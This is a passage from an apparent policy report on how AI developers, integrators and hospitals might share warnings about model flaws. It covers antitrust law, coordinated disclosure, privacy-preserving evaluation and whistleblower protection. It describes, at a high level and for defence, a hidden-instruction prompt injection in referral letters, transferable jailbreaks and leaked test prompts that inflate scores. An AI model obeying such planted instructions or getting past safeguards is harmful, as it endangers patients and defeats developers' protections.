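The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill on December 8 that would briefly extend the Act again. Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company that discovers an attack during a lapse has to decide whether to share information without that protection. An exemption for AI would need to last longer than these extensions to change lawyers' advice.

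### An exemption or clearer guidance

Companies have had less official guidance on cooperating with competitors since the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace them, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. The free-market group CEI was among those that asked for specific guidance on AI safety and security.

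A Just Security article, written by people who provided input on the Schiff–Banks bill, argues that guidance would help but not suffice. It would tell companies how the federal agencies intend to enforce the law, but would not stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. For example, a favourable statement from the Justice Department would not have prevented the subscribers from filing their lawsuit. Companies can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but the answer often takes months, and a jailbreak may be in use within hours.

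Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) expect existing law to distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion, and several would welcome guidance or faster answers from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance to legislation because an agency can change its guidance more easily than Congress can change a law that technology has overtaken. The Chamber selected the answers and published them without names, so they don't show how common these opinions are among experts.

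The Chamber had also asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. An expert who would refuse an exemption for those agreements might accept one for warnings. The Schiff–Banks bill combines both exemptions, which makes it harder to pass and gives its opponents a good argument against the whole bill. Congress could enact only the part on exchanging information. Exchanging jailbreaks is probably legal already, so the companies would lose little while waiting for Congress if the agencies issued a statement like the one in 2014.

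Companies that want to coordinate a delay need a statute rather than guidance, because guidance cannot make an agreement legal if a court considers it illegal per se. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger levels, so that they would not need an agreement with each other. Such a law would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement, but Congress would have to set the danger levels.

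AI developers may also be using antitrust law as an excuse, as the carmakers in Sandhaus and colleagues' study may be using privacy. Company lawyers often cite antitrust law as a reason not to cooperate, but Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries play a part. An antitrust exemption would be a useful test, because if companies still shared little, the law could not be the reason.

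### Developers and users outside the agreement

In August 2026 SpaceXAI and all smaller AI developers were outside the Forum. The Forum had announced in February that it would try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. A small developer has fewer people to look for jailbreaks, so it would gain more from each warning. It is also less able to afford legal advice on cooperating with rivals. The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs such companies, argues that unclear rules may lead them to abandon even useful cooperation.

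Sharing a jailbreak with a small group first reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it before anyone has fixed the vulnerability. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 39% with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The Forum could give all developers a general description of the attack and send the working prompt only to those that have agreed to secure it.

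Excluding competitors can also cause antitrust problems. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency whose members could block their own competitors from joining. A developer that could not get the Forum's warnings would have a similar complaint if customers or regulators came to expect developers to have them. Clear and equal conditions for joining would reduce this risk, as well as the suspicion that members use the Forum to protect themselves from competition.

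Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can use a warning to improve their next version but cannot repair the copies people already have. Users can also easily remove a model's trained refusals. Warnings about attacks on safeguards therefore help these developers less than they help developers who rent out access to a model and can block an attack for every customer at once. A warning about misread doses would still be useful, because hospitals running the model would want to install the corrected version.

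Chinese companies are among the main developers of open-weight models, and in much of their current cooperation, other developers treat them as a threat. Sending them the evidence used to catch them copying would be strange. But patients whose hospital uses a Chinese model face the same danger from "6u", and a warning about it reveals nothing that could help anyone build a weapon. The same is true of many ordinary faults. Developers could send such warnings to anyone, preferably by publishing them.

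Integrators like B are outside the Forum too, even though they see how people use the models. The Forum's published plans mention governments and other relevant stakeholders, but include no way for an integrator to send or receive a warning. ProMarket describes plans for a centre where companies in critical infrastructure would exchange information about AI security threats. If the centre included health care, B could report the hidden instruction there and might hear about similar ones. The dose fault would again be out of scope, because it does not involve an attack.

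## Telling affected companies about a flaw before the public knows

B does not belong to the Forum, but it could still warn A, D and every other company whose model obeys the hidden instruction. Security researchers have given warnings like this for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the companies that can fix it, and everyone keeps it secret until an agreed date, under a promise called an embargo.

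### From the first report to publication

For the hidden instruction, the sequence would be:

1. B, the finder, sends a coordinator a description of the attack and a made-up referral letter that reproduces it.
2. The coordinator finds out which other models obey the instruction and contacts their makers. The best-known coordinator in the United States is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. Each maker promises to keep the details secret for, say, 90 days, and then receives them.
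4. The makers repair their models and test the repairs.
5. On the set date, the coordinator and B publish the flaw, and hospitals learn what to install or change.

B's confidentiality agreement with A does not prevent B from reporting the attack, because B saw it in its own traffic. D gets a warning that originated with a company it has never dealt with, and learns nothing about A's release plans that would raise antitrust concerns.

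An ordinary confidentiality agreement might keep B silent for five years. An embargo is much shorter, and B can publish when it ends even if A has done nothing, so A has a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, typically allows 90 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

Some embargoes work without a contract. Volunteers and employees of many companies write the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel team that handles hardware flaws is not a formal body, so it cannot sign confidentiality agreements. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* instead offers companies a memorandum of understanding, which a developer's slides for the conference Kernel Recipes (2019) call an "NDA substitute". A chip maker would find it hard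 to sue a developer who broke this promise, but it could leave them out of the next warning, which most security engineers would strongly want to receive.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The kernel developers wrote these rules after Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors that let a malicious program read data belonging to other programs, such as passwords. Several teams discovered the flaws independently. They affected chips from more than one maker, and fixing them required changes to both operating systems and the chips' built-in software, so no company could have fixed them alone.

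| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Project Zero tells the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM |
| Within 10 days | ARM tells some of its customers |
| Second half of 2017 | Makers of operating systems and large cloud companies prepare repairs |
| January 2, 2018 | The technology site The Register reports a serious processor flaw |
| January 3 | The companies publish, and Intel contacts US-CERT, the government's cyber-warning team |
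| January 9 | The date on which the companies had planned to publish |

Project Zero set the embargo after consulting the companies, and extended it well beyond 90 days because the repairs were complicated. The embargo lasted about seven months and ended six days early because outsiders noticed the repairs. Linux developers work in public, and experts could see them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, without a convincing explanation. In late December an AMD engineer posted a note explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change, and readers could infer from it roughly where to look for the flaw.

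None of the companies told US-CERT or CERT/CC before January 3, SecurityWeek reports. Intel said it had told only companies that could help it make users safer, according to Silicon Republic's *Intel explains Meltdown and Spectre strategy to US authorities*. techpartner.news' *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* reports that Intel also saw no need to involve the authorities because hackers had not exploited the flaws. Both reasons have some merit, since US-CERT cannot repair a processor, but the agency could have prepared advice for power companies and hospitals. CERT/CC had to write its advice in a hurry and at first told people to replace their processors, but it soon told them to install the software updates instead.

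At a Senate hearing that July, Art Manion of CERT/CC called the delay in telling the government "probably too long", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Manion's organisation was among those not told early, but others agreed with him. Senator Bill Nelson complained to Bay News 9 (2018) that Intel's customers, including Chinese ones, had heard before the US government. A foreign customer told early could in theory tell its own government, which might use the flaw for spying. There is no public evidence that this happened.

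Two committee chairmen, John Thune and Greg Walden, made a more practical criticism in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018). Some companies have to test a repair extensively before installing it, so late notice leaves them exposed for longer. A hospital, for example, can't restart its monitors to try out an update. Many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws from the news, after their largest competitors had been working on repairs for months.

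### Choosing whom to tell

CyberScoop describes the difficulty as telling enough companies to repair the flaw without telling so many that it leaks. A rough calculation can help decide whether to tell one more company. Suppose the hidden instruction works on products in 1,000 hospitals, and each company told about it has a 1% chance of leaking it during a 90-day embargo. A leak would expose all 1,000 hospitals, so telling one more company would expose an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 hospitals. If that company serves 200 hospitals, telling it is clearly worthwhile, because otherwise all 200 would be unprotected on the day of publication. If it serves only four, telling it would on average expose more hospitals than it would protect.

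If exposure after a leak is about as harmful as exposure after publication, the coordinator should tell a company when its share of the exposed users is larger than its chance of leaking. The coordinator can still tell the small company before publication, but later than the others. If it does so nine days before publication, the company has a tenth of the time in which to leak. The expected harm from a leak falls to at most one exposed hospital, so telling the company becomes worthwhile. A private mailing list for organisations that distribute Linux similarly accepts embargoes of no more than 14 days.

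Nine days may be too short for a company that has to test its repair on medical equipment. Thune and Walden's criticism suggests telling the slowest companies first, even if they are small. The calculation also assumes that no attacker knows about the flaw yet. Once an attacker does, secrecy mostly keeps victims uninformed, and the coordinator should normally publish whatever advice it has.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

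Manion expected more flaws to affect many companies at once because products increasingly share suppliers, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy*. AI models can share a flaw even without a common supplier. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere reported that pieces of text they had developed against freely downloadable models also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers had told the companies beforehand.

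A coordinator can test for such a flaw more easily than for a processor fault, since it can rent most models and try the attack on each. Reaching the integrators would be much harder. No public list shows everyone who builds on A's model, so A would have to pass the warning on to B and the others through its supply contracts.

The second difficulty is that there may be no complete fix. The companies could block the texts the researchers had found in 2023, but the researchers could generate more. Similarly, A could train its model to ignore the hidden instruction, but a reworded version might still work. In that case, the attack would succeed less often after 90 days but would still be possible. The coordinator could then publish how often the attack succeeds and what hospitals can do about it, such as having a person check any patient the product moves sharply up the queue. It could share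 the working text only with developers that need it to test their models.

Embargoes with a fixed end date have nevertheless worked for AI. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT repeat text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later.

Some harmful behaviour, such as the misread "6u", involves no attacker, so a security team might reject a report of it as out of scope. Embargoing the report would also be a mistake, because nurses who know that a model misreads insulin doses will check them, and the information is of almost no use to a criminal.

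### Reports of AI flaws and dangerous capabilities

In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that outsiders report AI flaws on a standard form, giving the system's version, how to reproduce the behaviour, how often it occurs and whom it might harm. The group defined flaws broadly enough to include the dose fault. It wanted developers to accept such reports and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. It also wanted shared infrastructure to pass each report to every affected company. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators in their advice to California.

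A nurse at C could fill in most of that form, but she could not tell which other models misread "6u". Without someone to pass it on, her report would go no further than B or A. The shared infrastructure is therefore the part of the proposal most valuable to other hospitals, and probably also the hardest to fund.

Developers have adopted parts of this. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for reports of security bugs in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour, reasoning that these are seldom separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. In August 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of dangerous request. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeated ChatGPT Agent's biology safeguards, but participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts and findings. Someone who won that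 prize could not warn D, even if the same jailbreak worked on D's model. OpenAI could share the jailbreak through the Forum, but only with other members.

A separate proposal, from June 2024, applies coordinated disclosure to dangerous model capabilities that can also serve defence, such as finding weaknesses in software. Developers, outside researchers and others would report evidence of such a capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies able to act on the danger before the public hears of it. In one example, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure first.

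The experts interviewed for the proposal widely agreed that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A vague definition can lead some companies to send the coordinator too many reports for fear of missing a dangerous capability, or lead others to report nothing because they doubt that the legal protections apply. The proposal was also meant to fill gaps in the reporting required by a presidential executive order that the government has since rescinded.

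### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two years later, something much like the proposal's example happened. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The methods have had these weaknesses from the start. Before publishing the statement, the companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

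According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately briefing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) since the summer. The NSA protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. The government asked the companies to pause the work under discussion, partly for fear that China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

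| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The companies' findings, months before the public |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The existence of a new and valid discovery, through classified channels from its US partner |
| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | A briefing whose details it could not pass on |
| The public, on December 2 | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and organisations should switch to newer standards |
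| The public, on December 5 | Which two companies had found the weaknesses, and that the newer standards were unaffected |

The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

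Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. An embargo would have had no purpose, since nobody needed time to repair anything.

In December, by contrast, much of the internet needed time, but the remedy already existed. Cryptographers had designed newer standards to withstand future quantum computers, and these use different mathematics. An organisation can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old methods, just as B can write out units without seeing A's test set. US agencies could therefore issue useful advice while keeping the attack secret, and they added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

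The advice was less useful for deciding what to replace first. It also revealed something about the flaw, as advice specific enough to act on often does. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the new guidance with the NSA's standing recommendations and inferred the same day which kind of cryptography was probably affected. The Linux patches had exposed Meltdown in much the same way.

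Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised the secrecy on December 4, the day before the companies' statement. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised not to reveal them and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. That left the public with conflicting hints. Cloudflare's chief executive called the matter "a big deal", while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian feared a hurried upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

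He also asked whether the NSA had already known of the weaknesses and kept them for spying, which nobody without classified access can answer. According to VandeHei, the agency urged people to abandon the affected methods sooner than the companies had expected. But anyone who reports a flaw only to a government that also spies has to trust it to defend against the flaw rather than exploit it. Telling a second body whose only job is defence would reduce that risk, but would add one more place the information could leak from.

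The companies have set no date for publishing the details, and a date would be hard to choose. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. An embargo until then would last four years, compared with seven months for Meltdown and Spectre. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so others may well do so before 2030. Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and every month an organisation delays the switch adds to what they can store.

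## Computing shared results without exchanging the data

A company that reports a flaw, admits an evaluator or joins a pooled study has to let others read confidential information. Methods from cryptography and statistics can reduce how much they see. With these methods, two companies could compare lists of failures and learn only which failures appear on both, or a company could prove its model's test score without handing over the model. Some of these methods are routine in other fields, but their use for checking AI models is still mostly at the trial stage.

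### Comparing two lists of failures

Private set intersection lets two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Suppose D has also found the dose fault, and A and D each have three failure reports. They want to know which failures appear on both lists, because those may have a common cause, such as a public dataset that both companies trained on.

They could start by turning each report into a hash, a number that a fixed formula computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can practically run the formula backwards. But exchanging hashes would not keep the lists secret, because there are few enough error-prone abbreviations that D could hash them all and see which of those hashes appear on A's list.

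To prevent this, each company also raises its hashes to a secret power. In this toy example, both divide the result by 107 and keep only the remainder. A's secret power is 3 and D's is 5. A turns the hash 10 into 37, because 10³ is 1,000, which is 37 more than 9 × 107.

| Failure report | Who has it | Hash | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6u" read as 60 | A and D | 10 | 37 (A), 62 (D) | 39 |
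| "IU" (international units) read as "IV" (into a vein) | A | 14 | 69 | 44 |
| "µg" read as "mg" | A | 33 | 92 | 4 |
| "QD" (daily) read as four times a day | D | 81 | 11 | 47 |
| "5.0" read as 50 | D | 23 | 79 | 90 |

The exchange has four steps:

1. A sends 37, 69 and 92 to D.
2. D raises them to the fifth power and returns 39, 44 and 4 in the same order.
3. D sends its own numbers, 62, 11 and 79, to A.
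4. A raises them to the third power and returns 39, 47 and 90 in the same order.

The number 39 is on both lists, so each company knows that its first report matches one of the other company's. The order of the powers doesn't matter, because (h³)⁵ and (h⁵)³ are both h¹⁵. A also sees 47 and 90, but without D's secret power it cannot work out which reports they stand for.

With numbers this small, A could try every power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, for which nobody has published a practical way to find the power. But a large quantum computer could find it, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret might also matter.

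A laptop can use this method to compare lists of thousands of entries in seconds. Google's Chrome browser uses a similar method to check saved passwords against lists of stolen ones. Each company learns how long the other's list is, and has to trust that the entries on it are real.

For safety warnings, the main weakness is that the result contains only failures both companies already know about. If D had not found the dose fault, the comparison would not have alerted it. A and B could make better use of the method if A entered the abbreviations its model misreads, B entered those its hospitals write, and only B received the result. B would then know which abbreviations to write out, without telling A how its customers work or seeing the rest of A's list. But B could cheat by entering every abbreviation it can think of, so A should limit the number of entries. A and B also have to agree on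 spelling beforehand, because "6u" and "6 U" have unrelated hashes.

### Training a shared model on separate records

Federated learning lets organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. For example, C and another hospital could train a small model to flag impossible doses. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model. Each trains it on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. The coordinator averages the changes and sends out the updated model, and the process repeats, often hundreds of times.

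A hospital with more records usually counts for more in the average. If C has 300 corrected doses and raises one weight by 0.4, while the other hospital has 100 and raises it by 0.8, the shared weight rises by (300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.8) / 400 = 0.5.

The model changes that the hospitals send can reveal records, and researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes. The hospitals can prevent this by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total, so that the coordinator sees only the sum. This also makes it harder to notice a participant that sends harmful changes. Google has used federated learning for years to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, where thousands of phones contribute and each has little effect on the result.

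The method produces a better model, but nobody could learn from the new weights that "6u" is dangerous. A hospital that wants to know where a model fails would learn more from running the same test at many hospitals and collecting the scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that a platform called MedPerf does this for medical AI, using data that never leaves the hospital. The model has to be sent to the hospitals instead, which its maker may not want. MedPerf's developers have therefore also tested encrypted models for medical imaging inside a secure enclave.

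### Testing a model that the evaluator cannot copy

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. With an enclave, A could run its test set on D's model without having to trust D to delete the test items:

1. A and D agree on a program that runs the tests, and check that it sends out only the agreed result.
2. One of them rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts the program there.
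3. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the factory. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. A and D each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. Each also supplies a new random number for the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
5. A sends in its encrypted test set and D its encrypted model. The program sends D a list of the abbreviations its model misread, and the enclave shuts down.

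A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Trask and colleagues explain that if D wants to hide part of the code that runs its model, it can show that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

A and D still have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine, and to believe that the maker would not conspire with the cloud company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers of these enclaves have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. An enclave slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

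### Enclave trials from 2024 to 2026

Cloud companies rent out enclaves as an ordinary product, but evaluators have used them on AI models only in trials. In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined ran one such trial with Anthropic and staff of the British AI institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public material in place of secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

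The whole test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing the code and agreeing on it. A real test with lawyers and secret material would presumably take much longer.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tried a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their Amazon enclave had no graphics chip, so they compressed the model to fit and ran it on an ordinary processor.

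| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary graphics chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on exam questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |

If each of 30,000 dose tests took 50 tokens, the enclave would need more than nine days and the graphics chip about two hours. The enclave caused little of this delay, because the same number of processor cores generated only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave. The compression matters more for safety, since a compressed model can fail in cases where the original does not.

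Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way for customers to check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. They suggest repeating a test on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any of these enclaves could then leak the model or the test.

The first trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, into an enclave with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. The evaluation institute AVERI tested the model on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI tests. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation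 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

Evaluators want to hide their prompts because a model that has trained on them gets a misleadingly good score. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that evaluation prompts had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept them confidential. The enclave lets the evaluator check part of what it previously had to trust.

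The trial fell short of the full design. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it could not inspect everything. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service verified the attestation. Google therefore supplied the model, the computer and the check on the computer. This arrangement is probably good enough to keep prompts from entering training data by accident, but it gives weaker protection against deliberate cheating by Google.

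Trask and colleagues did not publish the tests' scores or running times, but their trial shows that two organisations can agree to entrust real secrets to an enclave. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024.

Hiding the prompts and answers also hides the faults from the company that could repair them. If such a test showed that a model misreads "6u", the evaluator would have to tell the model's maker separately. The evaluator could write new examples of the same error and keep the originals for the next test.

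The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on similar methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the agreement in March and described plans rather than results.

### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement could be that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose this procedure:

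1. An auditor chooses how to measure the model and what result would be acceptable.
2. The company publishes a commitment, a code computed from the model's weights. It does not reveal the weights, but the company cannot swap the model later without the auditor noticing.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the company cannot train the model on them first.
4. The company runs the model and sends the score with a proof.
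5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second.

The proof represents the model's calculations as polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree 10 have the same value for at most ten values of x. If the company has cheated, a check at one value of x chosen at random from two billion has at most a ten in two billion chance of missing it. The company also masks the numbers it sends so that they don't reveal the weights.

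With this kind of proof, nobody has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. But the company whose model is being tested sees the test questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time. The proof may also reveal something about the model's design. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) notes that its proofs disclose the general type of model.

The main drawback is computing time. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving one run of GPT-2 on just 16 tokens took between 104 and 526 seconds on ordinary processors, depending on the model's size. Systems that use graphics chips are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older one, zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer one and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve.

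| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

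These times come from different hardware and cover different statements, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Only zkLLMPoT is designed to prove a test score. The others prove that a model produced a particular output, and a company would have to combine many such proofs to establish a score. Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof, but measured the main steps separately on made-up numbers and added up the times. FlashProve by default checks only one token in each stretch of 1,024, and its model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

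Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without such a limit. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

Sable's proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. With Qwen2.5, this version's top-ranked next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A hospital should therefore insist that the supplier serve the version that the proofs cover.

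B can already test A's model by sending it doses, so a proof of the score would add little on its own. B would gain more from knowing that the model answering C's nurses next month is still the one it tested. Since a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer, B could ask for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the model has given them. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, 100 proofs would cost $6.40.

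### Publishing a count with noise

Even an anonymous total can reveal an individual input. For example, a group of hospitals might publish a running total of dose corrections that rises from 40 to 54 when hospital C joins and adds its past corrections. Anyone who knows that nothing else changed the total can work out that C had 14.

Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to the result. A method M satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if, for any two datasets X and Y that differ in one incident and any set S of possible results,

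P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(Y) ∈ S).

Adding or removing an incident can therefore make any result at most e^ε times more or less likely. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular incident is in the data could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

Suppose C wants to publish its own count of 14 corrections. One incident changes the count by 1, so C can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 2. The noise is larger than 6 in either direction with probability e^(−6/2), or about 5%. If C draws 2.3, it publishes 16 after rounding. Readers can conclude that the true number is probably between 10 and 22, which is accurate enough to show that the product has a problem.

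This protects single incidents but does not hide how many C had. To hide all 14, C would need noise with a scale of 28, which would often be larger than the count. A large group of hospitals could use such protection and still get a fairly accurate total. If 500 hospitals reported at most 20 corrections each, the scale would be 40, and a total of 3,000 would be off by more than 120, or 4%, only about 5% of the time. With only a few leading AI developers, the noise needed to hide one company's figures would usually obscure the result.

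The protection also weakens with each release. If the group published ten running totals with ε = 0.5 each, an incident included in all of them would be protected only at ε = 5, where the factor is about 148. Someone has to hold the true count and add the noise honestly. The calculation requires almost no computing power. The US Census Bureau used the method to publish results of the 2020 census.

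Differential privacy suits frequent, minor incidents but is a poor way to warn people about one serious accident, because the noise it adds is meant to hide any single case.

### What the mathematics cannot check

None of these methods can verify that the inputs are true. A could run a more careful model in the enclave than the one it sells, unless customers can check that they are using the same model. No comparable check exists for incident reports. If B leaves the nurses' corrections out of a joint count, even by mistake, the total will be wrong although the calculation is correct.

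The participants also have to agree on what they are counting. C might count every corrected dose as a near miss, while another hospital counts only those that reached a patient. An analyst with access to the records would probably notice the difference, but in a joint computation nobody sees them, so the hospitals have to agree on a definition first and test it on invented records. OpenMined's software lets each side upload a mock version of its data or model, which the other can use to write and test its code.

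A company also needs a reason to take part, and Sandhaus and colleagues found incentives a bigger obstacle to sharing than a lack of tools. Google could gain from its trial because a good score is more credible when nobody can accuse the company of having seen the test. A would gain much less from a test showing that its model misreads insulin doses. To stop A from withholding a bad score, B could make the test a condition of the supply contract and have A agree, before anyone knows the score, that B will receive it.

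## Disclosures the law protects despite a confidentiality agreement

Suppose A's managers decide to tell nobody about the dose fault until they have a repair, which could take months. A's safety contact has twice asked them to send B a notice, and they have refused. The engineer who found the fault can still tell some people without A's permission, because a few statutes override confidentiality agreements, though each limits who may speak, about what and to whom.

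### The immunity in US trade-secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets owners sue, but it also contains an immunity. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley had proposed one in an amendment published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Under the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret on three conditions:

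- The individual tells a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney.
- The disclosure is confidential.
- Its only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

A person can also include a secret in a court filing under seal, which keeps it from the public. Someone who sues an employer for retaliation may share the secret with a lawyer and use it in the case, also under seal.

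If A's engineer suspects that A is breaking the law, the engineer could show a lawyer the test set and ask which law applies. This is probably the best first step, because engineers can seldom tell whether staying silent about a fault is illegal.

The immunity covers any individual, whoever employs them. An engineer at B who learned A's error rates under the confidentiality agreement could report them to a regulator. B is a company, so it could not safely rely on the immunity if it sent A's secrets to the regulator in its own name.

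The protection applies only to liability under trade-secret law. A could still dismiss the engineer or sue for breach of the employment contract, though a court may refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime. According to the legal database Lexaris, the statute also leaves people liable for other unlawful acts, such as obtaining material by unauthorised means. An engineer who broke into a colleague's files to collect evidence would have no immunity for the break-in.

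In any contract that governs confidential information, employers must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. PolicyRisk explains that an employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee. The rule also applies to contractors and consultants.

### Two European directives

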